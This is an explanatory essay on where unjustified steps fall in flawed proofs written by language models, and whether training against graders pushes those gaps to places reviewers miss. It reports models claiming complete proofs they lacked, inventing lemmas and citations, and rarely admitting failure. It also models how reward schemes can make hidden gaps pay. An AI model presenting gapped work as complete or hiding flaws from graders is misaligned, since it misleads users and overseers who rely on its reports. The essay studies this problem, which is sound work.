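# Where gaps fall in flawed AI-written proofs, and whether this shows optimisation for grader approval

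## Proofs, gaps and the question of where gaps fall

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from accepted facts by steps a reader can check. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Many of these proofs are correct, but many are not. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of leading models on 245 university problems. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of those at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, according to the paper's automatic grader.

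A failed proof often looks successful because it reaches a confident conclusion, even though some step along the way lacks adequate justification. The location of that step may help explain why it is there. Weak steps where graders seldom look would hint that training rewarded the appearance of correctness. A more ordinary explanation would fit if the weak steps fell at the hardest point of the mathematics or where human authors also tend to skip steps.

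### An answer is not a proof

Much of the evidence comes from olympiads, contests for mathematically gifted school students. Some contests, such as the AIME, a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), ask only for numerical answers, which a computer can check against the correct ones. The USAMO and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) ask for proofs. IMO contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day.

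A contestant can have the full answer to a problem and very little of the proof, as with one of the six 2025 USAMO problems that *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gave to language models. The task is to find every positive integer k for which the kth powers of the entries in each row of Pascal's triangle average to a whole number. A few minutes of arithmetic suggest that the answer is all even k. Ruling out odd k takes one line. Row 2 has the entries 1, 2 and 1, so the average is (2 + 2ᵏ)/3, and for odd k the numerator leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that every even k works for every row.

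Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often models reach the right answer without a valid proof. They took problems from answer-only contests, kept the solutions with the right final answer, and had human judges read the arguments. Three of the models were about equally good at finding answers, but only 59.5% of the correct answers from one of them, OpenAI's o3, came with a valid proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost just 8% of its accuracy when answers also needed a valid proof to count.

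### How graders score a proof

Each solution at the IMO earns a whole number of points, up to seven. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), a jury of team leaders approves a marking scheme before the contest. After the contest, the contestant's team leaders and a group of official markers assess the solution independently. Two of the markers and the leader then agree on a score. If they can't, the dispute may eventually go to the jury.

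Olympiad points are not proportional to the work done. The blog post *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024) describes the traditional scale: 7 for a solved problem, 6 for a tiny, repairable slip, 5 for a small gap outside the central argument, but only 2 for "lots of genuine progress". If a problem splits into two parts, either part alone might earn 2 points and both together 7. A gap in the central argument therefore loses far more points than one at the edge.

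A grading scheme makes this specific by listing the achievements for which a grader awards points. The USAMO publishes none, so Petrov and colleagues wrote their own, and two judges scored every solution. Problem 1 of 2025 asks for a proof that, once an odd number n is large enough, all the digits of nᵏ written in base 2n exceed a given number d. The scheme awards 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rewriting that formula in a form one can bound, 2 for the bound itself, and 1 for a justified choice of how large n must be. A solver who asserts the rewritten formula without proving it risks losing 3 points, the most awarded for any step.

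Other graders use coarser marks. For the Open Proof Corpus, 13 judges with experience of the IMO or of national selection for it labelled 5,062 proofs correct or incorrect, with "correct" meaning at least 5 points out of 7. When two judges read the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each judge's error rate is about 5%.

Models can also grade proofs. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, matched the human verdict on 89.3% of the proofs in Dekoninck and colleagues' held-out test set. Kong and colleagues accepted a proof only if their grading model found it valid in all eight of its readings. They reasoned that a single reading can easily miss a subtle flaw.

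### What counts as a gap

A gap is a step that the writer asserts without adequate justification, whether or not it is true. A false step asserts something untrue. Every false step is also a gap, since nothing can adequately justify an untrue claim, but many gaps are true claims. A core step contains the main difficulty of the problem. A routine step is one that a competent reader could fill in by standard means. In the Pascal's triangle problem, the claim that even k always work is the core step, and the remainder on division by 3 is routine.

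How much a writer can leave out of an adequate proof depends on the reader and on the rules of the occasion, and Dekoninck and colleagues had to write those rules down for their judges. The judges could forgive a skipped step that follows without much reasoning, or a missed special case that is easy to settle. They were to fail a proof that calls a step trivial when it isn't immediately obvious, that omits heavy algebra (even if it outlines the method), or that cites a theorem that is hard to find online. Because the prompt had told the models not to skip steps, the judges were to assume that a model that called a step trivial without good reason did not know how to prove it, which is a stricter presumption than professional mathematicians usually face.

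Gaps come in several forms. The most obvious is a phrase such as "it is easy to see" in place of an argument. A writer may also prove some cases and skip the rest, or state a lemma (a helper result) without proving it. Kong and colleagues give the example of a model-written proof that assumes, with no justification, that a certain subspace splits into simpler pieces.

Some proofs rest on a citation to a source that doesn't exist. On a 2025 USAMO problem about sharing out cupcakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited "Lemma 7" of a paper with an emoji in its title, which Petrov and colleagues judged to be invented. The lemma was close to a restatement of the problem, so the citation replaced nearly the whole proof. Another common gap comes from generalising from special cases. On a problem about polynomials in the same contest, an older Google model, Flash-Thinking, worked through the polynomial with roots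 1, 2, …, n and declared the result proved for all the polynomials in question.

### One small theorem, proved well and badly

Take the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n. Here is a full proof.

> The expression n³ − n factors as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so 2 divides the product. One of any three is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides the product. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides it as well.

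The core step is the pair of observations about consecutive numbers. The factorisation is routine (multiply it out to check), and so is the last sentence. Now three flawed versions, beginning with a bare "clearly":

> n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is clearly divisible by 6.

The next treats only even n:

> Let n be even. Then 2 divides n, and one of n − 1, n and n + 1 is a multiple of 3, so 6 divides their product, which is n³ − n. Hence 6 divides n³ − n for every n.

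And the last checks only small n:

> For n = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the values are 0, 6, 24, 60, 120. All are multiples of 6, and the pattern continues.

Every mathematical statement in these three versions is true, but each version has a gap. The "clearly" version and the small-numbers version don't prove the core step at all. The even-numbers version proves it only for even n, and would be complete if it added that n − 1 is even when n is odd.

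The "clearly" version is the hardest to judge. Its writer may know the argument well, and a reader who also knows it will fill it in almost without noticing. In a long olympiad proof that used this fact in passing, the step would be routine and "clearly" would be acceptable. Here, proving the fact is the whole problem. Whether a step is core or routine depends on what the problem asks, so a reader can't tell from the sentence alone.

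A small change to the last version produces a false step. Someone who tried only n = 1, 3, 5 and 7 would get 0, 24, 120 and 336, all multiples of 24, and might write that 24 always divides n³ − n, so 6 must too. The claim about 24 is false, because n = 2 gives 6. The conclusion about 6 is true, so a grader who looked only at the last line would find no error.

### Three meanings of "where"

Where a gap falls can mean how far into the text it comes, or whether the unsupported step is core to the argument or routine. It can also mean how the step is worded, since a gap may be introduced with "clearly", covered by a citation, or written in a sentence that looks like all the others.

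Studies record errors in different ways. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026), which tests models on proofs about route-planning algorithms for robots, reports how far into a proof the first error appears on average, as a percentage. It sorts the errors by kind separately. The USAMO judges recorded and classified the first faulty or poorly explained step in each solution.

Kong and colleagues argue against stopping at the first error, because models often make small slips before the failure that matters. Their annotators read until they reached a fatal error, one that breaks the whole argument, and separately noted recoverable errors, which a minor correction or a little more justification would fix.

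One of their examples shows why the choice matters. A model tried to prove that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. At step 5 it mixed up two sign conventions, a recoverable error. At step 9, the last, it declared the only kind of curve that passes a necessary test for being shortest to be the shortest, without showing that a shortest curve exists. The conclusion is true, but the missing existence argument is a gap in a core step. A tally of first errors would have recorded the sign error, around the middle of the proof, instead of this gap at the end.

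The same example shows that a search for telltale phrases can miss a gap. Step 9 names a respectable technique, the method of Lagrange multipliers, at the point where the gap falls, and doesn't use words like "clearly" or "trivially".

An error can also be fatal without being a gap in a core step. Kong and colleagues count proving only one direction of an "if and only if" statement as a fatal error, but the missing direction may be the easy one. The even-numbers proof above is somewhat similar, since it fails to prove the full claim but is routine to repair.

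### Where the reward comes from

Training for these models includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts, a scoring procedure marks each one, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the conventional score depends on whether the final answer matches the known one. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, point out that this can reward a right answer reached by bad logic, and that it is no use for problems that ask only for a proof. They instead based the reward on a grade for the proof. Experts scored sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatal errors or critical gaps). The team then trained a model to grade as the experts did, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s| for predicting a score s′ when the expert had given s. Under that formula alone,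 the grader could get full marks for predicting the right score while inventing the faults behind it, so the team trained another model to check that the reported faults were real. The grader's score then became the reward for the model that writes the proofs. A gap therefore lowers that model's reward only if the grader catches it, in which case the deduction can be half a point or the full point.

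There are three competing explanations for the gaps in models' proofs. Optimisation for approval means that training, or selecting the proof a grader prefers from several, has favoured proofs that graders accept whether or not they are correct. The model need not intend this. Honest error means that the model cannot do the step, or does not notice that it failed. Imitation means that the model copies the wording and omissions of human proofs without the reasoning that justified those omissions.

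## What graders found in the 2025 olympiad proofs

Each of the three explanations has to fit what human graders saw in 2025, when several teams with olympiad experience read models' proofs line by line. Petrov and colleagues started within hours of the release of that year's USAMO problems. They gave the six problems to eleven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, four times each, and collected 264 solutions. Two of four judges graded each solution.

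### Low scores and claims of success

The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini averaged between 8 and just over 10. The other seven models averaged 2 points or fewer. Most of the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the easiest two. No model averaged as much as 1 point out of 7 on any of the other four problems.

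Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have succeeded. The notable exceptions were two of o3's attempts at Problem 2, in which it said it could not produce a rigorous solution. The judges could therefore learn almost nothing about whether a proof was complete from the model's claim that it was.

The prompt had told the models that humans would grade their work and instructed them to show every step, adding: "Do not skip important steps, as this will reduce your grade." Even so, o3-mini, another OpenAI model, frequently labelled essential steps "trivial". It came last, with 0.9 points out of 42, and o1-pro averaged 1.2, yet the judges found both models' solutions clear, logical and easy to follow. Petrov and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave these models extra training in coherent presentation. If so, that training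 made the proofs readable but not correct, at least on these problems.

Another habit points more directly to training. When the reward depends on a final answer, developers usually tell the model to box that answer so that a program can find it. Many models also boxed an answer on the USAMO, where most problems have no final answer. On the Pascal's triangle problem, the model QwQ worked out that the solution was all even numbers. It then reasoned that a boxed answer was required and that the smallest solution was probably wanted, so it boxed the number 2. The reward had evidently shaped what the model wrote, but boxing an unnecessary answer is very different from leaving a gap in a proof.

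Gemini 2.5 Pro's invented "Lemma 7" came from an attempt at Problem 6, the cupcake problem. All four of its attempts at that problem cited works that the judges could not trace. Petrov and colleagues noticed such citations mostly on problems where the model was struggling. They suspect that Gemini had trained with internet access and, when it could not look up a reference, made up a convincing one. If so, the false citations would result from missing tools, and optimisation for grader approval would not be needed to explain them.

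The judges also sorted the first failure in each solution into four classes. The most common was "logic", which covered fallacies and unjustified leaps. "Assumption" covered unproven or incorrect assumptions, "creativity" covered strategies that were wrong from the outset, and "algebra/arithmetic" covered serious miscalculations. On Problem 4, for example, o3-mini's argument depended on the unstated and false assumption that a certain point lay outside a certain circle.

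Miscalculation was rare, except in the original DeepSeek-R1. On Problem 5, that model added the fourth powers of the entries in row 7 of Pascal's triangle, got 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8, and concluded that k = 4 fails. The true sum, 3,395,016, is divisible by 8. Anyone with a calculator can find this mistake, so training to get past graders seems an unlikely cause.

### Where one proof breaks

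One of the judges' examples of a logical error comes from Problem 2, which concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every divisor of P of degree k has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a non-real root.

A natural plan is to suppose that all the roots are real and look for a contradiction. For any k of the roots, the product of the corresponding factors (x − r) is a divisor of degree k, so it is enough to find k roots for which this product has no zero coefficient.

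Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, followed this plan. It fixed k − 1 of the roots and varied the last one, for which there are always at least two choices. It then showed, correctly, that if two choices both produce a zero in the same position, a particular coefficient in the product of the fixed factors must be zero. In the next sentence, which begins "Continuing this logic", it asserted that all the coefficients of that product would be zero. That is impossible because the leading coefficient is 1, so Claude concluded that some choice of the last root leaves no zero anywhere.

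The judges objected that Claude had proved a result for one position and then claimed it for all of them. The argument doesn't show that when one coefficient is zero, the next must be zero too.

There is a second hole, which a small example shows. Let P have the roots 1, 2, −3 and −2/3, and let k be 3. Fix the roots 1 and 2. If the third root is −3, the product is x³ − 7x + 6, which has no x² term. If it is −2/3, the product is x³ − (7/3)x² + 4/3, which has no x term. Both choices fail, but in different positions, so the last root that Claude promised does not exist for this pair. (The theorem itself is safe. The roots 1, −3 and −2/3 give a product with no zero coefficient.)

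A correct proof can use Claude's calculation, but it needs two more ideas. The first is to take k + 1 of the roots and leave out one at a time, which gives k + 1 products. Each product has a zero coefficient in one of k − 1 middle positions, so two of them must have a zero in the same position. Claude's calculation then shows that the factor these two products share has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero. The second idea is that two neighbouring coefficients can't both be zero when the roots are real, distinct and nonzero.

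Claude 3.7 did the routine algebra but missed both of the ideas that make the problem hard. It averaged half a point on this problem, and no other model did better. It wrote "Continuing this logic" where the two ideas should be, so the gap is in the core step. We would expect a gap there if the error were honest, but Petrov and colleagues chose the passage to illustrate a type of mistake, so it can't show how often gaps fall in the core step.

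### An invitation to admit defeat

For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues told their models to state clearly when they were unsure of a step or could not prove an intermediate result, and described this as "much preferable" to a false claim. Among more than 1,700 incorrect proofs, only 114 (under 7%) stated that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3, and even o3 was more likely to write an incorrect proof than to admit failure. The USAMO prompt never told the models that they could admit to being stuck, but these results make that a much weaker explanation for why they so seldom did.

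The corpus also shows how models fail on easier problems than the USAMO's. Its 1,010 problems come mostly from school-level contests, and Dekoninck and colleagues adjusted the mix as they went, aiming for problems that models would solve about half the time. Of the resulting proofs, 43% were correct. Many of the wrong proofs are therefore for problems that the same model could solve on another attempt, or that another model could solve, whereas most of the 2025 USAMO problems were too hard for the models.

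The judges wrote a short justification for each verdict and could highlight the sentences that had decided it. After several hundred proofs, they also received a summary of each solution and a list of up to four suspected problems, both written by o4-mini. The problems included steps called obvious without proof, skipped computations and obscure citations. The judges reported that this help made them faster and better at finding errors, but it could also have steered them towards the listed faults. Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how closely the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's own, though that test doesn't show whether the list affected which faults the judges picked out.

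The judges found that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited problem G8 from the 2004 IMO Shortlist, the pool from which the contest problems are chosen, in more than 15 solutions. G8 is a geometry problem, but many of the solutions that cited it had nothing to do with geometry. The citations consistently came where the model seemed to be stuck, and no other model did this.

The paper's example is a puzzle about contestants in a queue, who pay a euro each time they jump forward. The solver must find the most money the organisers can collect. Gemini set up two equations and substituted one into the other, but this gave only an identity, which is true for any numbers. Gemini acknowledged that the approach had failed, writing that the result "does not help by itself". In the next line it cited a bogus authority, the argument from the solution notes to G8.

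Difficulty explains well why Gemini got stuck where that citation appears, but less well why it filled the gap with a citation when the prompt let it say that the step was missing. Something other than honest error must explain why Gemini continued the proof as though it hadn't got stuck.

Other examples from the corpus look more like plain confusion. In one inequality proof, DeepSeek-R1 showed that a quantity X is at least 3 − S/3 and that S is at least 3, then concluded that X is at least 2. But 3 − S/3 gets smaller as S grows, so S ≥ 3 implies only that this lower bound is at most 2. The faulty step is a single inequality sign in a line of algebra, and is not marked by a word like "clearly".

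xAI's Grok 3 Mini had to prove that the corners of a certain triangle always lie on the inscribed circle of another. It considered the equilateral case and referred to calculations for a specific triangle, attributing small discrepancies in the numbers to rounding errors. It then concluded, citing symmetry, that the result held for every acute-angled triangle.

### Six fallacies

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed classification of errors. Seven evaluators, who were former olympiad medallists or had doctoral training in a relevant field, assessed solutions to 455 IMO Shortlist problems from 2009 to 2023. The five models were slightly older than most of those above and did even worse. The best, DeepSeek-R1, solved 3.8% of the problems, and two solved none.

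The evaluators looked for six fallacies:

- proof by example, which draws a general conclusion from a few cases
- proposal without verification, which puts forward a method or claim without arguing for it
- inventing wrong facts, including theorems that do not exist
- begging the question, which assumes what needs proof
- solution by trial and error, where the answer comes from guesswork
- calculation mistakes serious enough to undermine the conclusion

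Invented facts were the most frequent fallacy in four of the models and the second most frequent in the fifth. Proposals without verification came second overall, often opening with phrases such as "It is easy to show that..." and giving no argument. After reading the reasoning that DeepSeek and Gemini produce before their answers, Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the model often has trouble selecting which calculations and statements to include in its final text. If so, some gaps may be steps that the model worked out but omitted from the proof, rather than steps it could not do.

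This ranking differs from the USAMO result, where faulty logic came first, but much of the difference may come from the labels. The USAMO scheme treats an invented lemma as an unproven assumption, while "it is easy to show" could count as an unjustified leap, which falls under logic. The USAMO judges also classified only the first failure, while Mahdavi and colleagues allowed several fallacies per solution. The recurring faults are much the same in both studies and in the Open Proof Corpus.

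Comparing kinds of problem within *Brains vs. Bytes* is more useful. Proof by example and trial and error were more common on problems that asked for a final answer, while on problems that asked only for a proof, the models more often invented facts or made proposals they did not verify. This suggests that the models resorted to whatever would get them to the required ending. A few test cases can yield a number, but when the conclusion is already given, the solver has to supply something that connects the assumptions to it.

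Mahdavi and colleagues conjecture that the invented facts come from reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. They did not test this by comparing models with different training. The pattern would also arise if a model could not work out the next step and kept writing in the style of the solutions it had learned from.

### From 16 points to full marks

MathArena, an evaluation platform run by several of the researchers behind the USAMO study, then graded publicly available models on the six problems of the July 2025 IMO. GPT-5 led with 16 points out of 42. The judges described familiar flaws. Grok 4 often gave an answer with hardly any argument, and Gemini again relied on theorems that do not exist.

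Experimental systems from Google and OpenAI did far better that summer. Both earned full credit on the same five problems and missed the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this revealed little, because the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

The kind of failure that filled the 2025 USAMO study had largely disappeared from that contest within a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) gives MathArena's results for the 2026 USAMO. A jury of models graded the solutions, and people then reviewed every one. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 95.2%. Other models scored much lower, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 47.0%.

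The human judges' published remarks now dealt mainly with how well the proofs read. They consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, with clear sections and lemmas. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to explain intermediate steps. Among open models from China, Qwen3.5-397B often wrote solutions that were too short and left out important details, while GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse. The judges meant these as comments on presentation, separate from correctness, so the comments do not show whether Qwen3.5-397B could have supplied the missing details.

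Models still made false claims of proof after reaching high contest scores. MathArena also took statements from recent research papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it recognised that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof. The pass rates were 71.7% for GPT-5.5, 37.7% for GPT-5.4 and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Any purported proof of a false statement must contain a false step, so this test produces many flawed proofs. But the grader only had to decide whether the model was attempting a proof, not find the flaw.

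*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that official markers at the 2026 IMO gave a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Four problems earned full marks, and Problems 3 and 6 earned one point each. The system's own verifier and a separate jury of models had both scored the proofs at about 32, and the whole difference came from those two problems. Moshkov and colleagues see this as a blind spot that the model graders share.

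They also report a set of 30 practice problems on which the system's verifiers unanimously accepted 25 proofs. The separate jury gave 23 of these full marks, took a point off another for a minor formality, and gave the last one 0. That proof treated the columns of an arrangement as interchangeable when they were not, and an explicit counterexample refutes its answer. Appealing to symmetry is a standard and usually harmless way to shorten a proof, but here the whole result depended on it.

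Results on the 2026 IMO varied widely between models. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which presents software for running models on long tasks, tested five models on all six problems. The grading was stricter than the IMO's, giving 7 points for a complete argument and 0 if any step the proof depended on was unproved. A different leading model audited each solution, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to complete the contest both in AutoFyn and in its developer's own coding agent. The less capable models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs across the two kinds of agent. A companion study by Hasan and colleagues analyses where those proofs fail.

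AI models still make more errors in research mathematics. In the second round of First Proof, a test set by leading mathematicians, the best model got six or seven of ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

### What the judges did not record

The 2025 studies did not collect the evidence needed to show that mistakes tend to fall where they are hard to detect, though some developers already treat this as settled. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project to train a small model to prove theorems, tells its model grader that "LLMs often bluff, hiding their mistakes in subtle areas that are difficult to detect." This may still be sensible advice for a grader.

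The USAMO judges did not record whether the first failure fell in a core or a routine step, or how likely another grader would have been to miss it. Their "logic" and "assumption" categories can each cover both false steps and true but unproved ones. The highlighted sentences in the Open Proof Corpus come closer to providing the missing information because they mark a place in the text. Relating that place to graders' attention would also require measuring how often graders overlook a flaw there.

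These records also contain only the flaws that judges noticed, a limitation that labelling the same verdicts more carefully would not remove. If every judge overlooked a gap, the proof was marked correct and the gap was not counted. Individual judges certainly missed some errors, since Dekoninck and colleagues traced most disagreements between their judges to errors that one of them had overlooked. If training had pushed gaps towards places that graders seldom check, the 2025 studies would have been most likely to miss those gaps.

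## The case that training for approval puts gaps where graders do not check

A gap that escapes the grader costs a model nothing in training. The case for optimisation for approval starts from this fact and has four premises:

1. Some of the proofs that a model writes contain gaps.
2. Graders detect gaps in some places less often than in others.
3. A proof whose gap goes unnoticed earns the same reward as a correct proof.
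4. Training makes rewarded patterns more common.

If all four hold, the gaps that remain should collect where graders look least, even if the model began by leaving them at random.

### Gaps that graders miss

The first premise probably still holds even though GPT-5.5 scores 98% on the USAMO, because models learn little from problems that they always solve. In a common training method called GRPO, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt is judged only against the others. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the calculation, which subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the spread of the scores. If every attempt gets full marks, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. It learns from problems on which its scores vary, and on those it is probably still writing some flawed proofs.

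The second premise requires graders to miss gaps more often in some places than in others. If their mistakes were random, a gap would be equally likely to be missed wherever it fell, and grading could not shift gaps from one place to another.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or bare assertion at the step the problem was meant to test. They compared a model's verdicts with those of experts and found that in mathematics the model tended to overlook false reports of checks and unproved lemmas on which the whole solution rested. One solution claimed an exhaustive check that a certain number was prime. The model accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

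A majority vote among three models still missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. Ren and colleagues conclude that voting can't average these errors away, because the models tend to make the same ones.

Some of the misses, especially in physics and chemistry, occurred because the judge couldn't do the science needed to spot the shortcut. This supports the second premise but complicates the conclusion. If the writer and the grader are similar models, the steps the grader can't check may also be ones the writer can't do. Honest errors would then fall in the less-checked places even if training for approval had no effect.

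### What one round of grading does

Suppose that each flawed proof has exactly one gap. Let gᵢ be the share of gaps that fall in place i, and let dᵢ be the detection rate there. A gap in place i survives with probability 1 − dᵢ, so among the flawed proofs that the grader accepts, the share with a gap in place i is

> gᵢ(1 − dᵢ) / Σⱼ gⱼ(1 − dⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the places.

Suppose 100 flawed proofs have one gap each, 50 in a well-checked place and 50 in a less-checked one. If the grader detects 80% of the gaps in the well-checked place and 20% in the other, it catches 40 and 10 gaps and accepts the remaining 50 proofs. Of the accepted proofs, 10 have their gap in the well-checked place and 40 in the less-checked place. The less-checked place's share of the gaps therefore rises from 50% among all the flawed proofs to 80% among the accepted ones.

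A better grader would not necessarily change that figure. With detection rates of 0.98 in the more-checked place and 0.92 in the less-checked place, only 5 of the 100 flawed proofs would pass, but 4 of those 5 would have their gap in the less-checked place, because a gap there would still be four times as likely to escape detection.

One objection to the third premise is that a correct step also earns full marks, so a gap never earns more than a proof. This holds only when the model can prove the step. When it can't, it can leave the gap in view, leave it where the grader may miss it, or say that it has no proof. Of these, the hidden gap is the most likely to earn full marks.

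Another objection is that graders notice some gaps and forgive them. An olympiad grader may see a skipped routine step and rightly deduct nothing. In training, that gap loses no more marks than one the grader overlooked, so dᵢ should measure the expected loss of marks. Gaps in routine steps might therefore show only that the model had learned what graders allow a writer to omit.

### Repeated rounds

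If accepted proofs go through the same check again, the numerator becomes gᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵏ after k checks. For the 100 flawed proofs, the expected numbers are:

| Checks passed | Gaps left in well-checked place | Gaps left in less-checked place | Share in less-checked place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 32 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 25.6 | 98% |

The number of hidden gaps falls from row to row, but their share of what remains rises. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses a more general version, in which each error has its own chance of getting past the checker. The errors that reach later checks are mostly hard to catch, because earlier checks have tended to remove the easier ones.

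Repeated checks can miss far more errors when some errors are harder to catch than others. In one of Han's examples, half the candidate answers are correct and a single check catches 70% of the errors on average. If every error were equally easy to catch, about 6 in a million of the answers that passed ten checks would be wrong. If some errors are moderately harder to catch than others, the figure is 1.8%, or about 18,000 in a million. Errors that the checker never catches will remain however many checks are run.

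Han recommends using a different kind of checker instead of more checks, and *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) quantifies the benefit. Using four checkers with independent blind spots cut the rate of persistent errors from 0.25 to 0.14. Perfectly reliable audits of a random 40% of items cut it only to 0.22, because most of the audits covered items where the original checker already worked well.

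Training repeats the process differently, because the model writes new proofs each time. If its next flawed proofs have gaps in exactly the same proportions as the ones the grader last accepted, the right-hand column of the table stays the same. This assumes that detection rates stay fixed as the model changes and that all gaps in one place are equally easy to catch. The calculation would also change if proofs had several gaps, since the grader would accept a proof with a hidden gap only if it missed the others too.

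### Does training make hidden gaps more common?

The main objection to the fourth premise is that training also rewards correct proofs, which pass more reliably than any flawed one. Suppose that out of every 100 proofs a weak model writes, 20 are correct, 40 have a gap where graders check, and 40 have a hidden gap. If correct proofs always pass, the grader accepts 60 proofs, 32 of which have a hidden gap. Training the model to copy the accepted proofs in these proportions would raise the share of its proofs with hidden gaps from 40% to 53%.

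A stronger model might start with 60 correct proofs and 20 gaps in each place. The grader now accepts 80 proofs, and 16 of them have a hidden gap. That is 20% of the accepted proofs, the same share as at the start, and another round brings it down to about 17%. Hidden gaps become more common only while their chance of passing, here 80%, is above the average for all the model's proofs. Yet for both models, hidden gaps rise from half of all gaps to 80% in the first round. The approval view can therefore be right about where gaps fall even while the model's proofs are getting better.

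In theory, repeated selection could either remove gaps or leave those the grader never catches. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that a model repeatedly retrained on selected outputs converges on those with the highest reward. In the example, correct proofs would eventually win out because they always pass. But a proof with a gap that the grader never catches would get the same reward as a correct one, so selection would not remove it.

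Experiments show more clearly that errors a checker misses survive training than that training makes them more common. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* found that errors in the checker's blind spot persisted through training but did not become more common overall. Formal proofs, which a computer checks, give a stronger example. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), training taught a model to exploit loopholes in the checks and submit fake proofs, and closing the loopholes largely stopped it. That makes the fourth premise plausible, but those loopholes were in software, so the result may not apply to tired or hurried readers.

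### Selection, habit and writing for the grader

Optimisation for approval could work in three ways, which differ in how much they require of the model.

The least demanding explanation is selection among finished proofs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use a scoring model to choose the best of several answers. This best-of-n selection doesn't change the model that wrote the answers, but it can still produce the pattern in the table because readers see only the chosen proofs.

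The selection can be severe. For their hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 candidate proofs and refined them until one passed 64 readings or the search had run for 16 rounds. If the readings were independent, a gap that a single reading misses 90% of the time would pass all 64 about once in 850 tries, while a gap missed 99% of the time would pass more than half the time. The search therefore removes most flawed proofs, but the gaps that survive are ones that grader almost never detects.

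A habit has a deeper effect than selection because it changes the proofs the model writes in the first place. Liu and colleagues describe how a scoring model can create a habit, either by filtering the training examples or by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning. Habits can also pass between models. The *QED-Nano* team first trained its small model on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, so the small model could have picked up patterns that DeepSeek's grader had rewarded.

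Neither selection nor habit requires the model to have any intention or any information about a grader. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, warns that a checker can lose its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones when a reward shapes answers to get past it, a process the paper compares to natural selection.

The most demanding possibility is that a model represents its grader and writes to win its approval. Shao and colleagues deliberately train part of this ability. They teach their model to grade its own proofs as the grader would, to make it "explicitly aware of its reward function", so that it can find and repair faults before it submits a proof.

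They also reward honesty. The proof's grade counts for 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the model's self-assessment counts for 24%. Suppose that the model knows its proof has a fatal gap. If the grader catches the gap, admitting it earns 0.24 and claiming completeness earns nothing. If the grader misses it, the claim earns the full 1 but the admission earns only 0.76, because the self-assessment now disagrees with the grade. (This assumes that the model checking the self-assessment gives it full marks whenever the two grades agree.)

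On average, then, admitting the gap earns more than a false claim only if the grader is more likely than not to catch the gap. In the well-checked place, where the detection rate is 0.8, admission earns 0.34 and a false claim earns 0.20. In the less-checked place, where the rate is 0.2, admission earns 0.66 and a false claim earns 0.80, so the scheme discourages honesty there.

The reported results are more encouraging than that arithmetic suggests. Shao and colleagues report that on contest problems the model did not fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. They also retrain the grader on proofs that are hard to check, so its detection rates can change, while the table assumes they are fixed. But in the last two rounds an automatic procedure supplied all the labels, and it marked a proof as correct if repeated readings found no legitimate fault. A proof with a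 gap that every reading missed would therefore have entered the grader's training data labelled as correct. The team's quality checks found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, which suggests that this was uncommon.

### Rewards for the final answer

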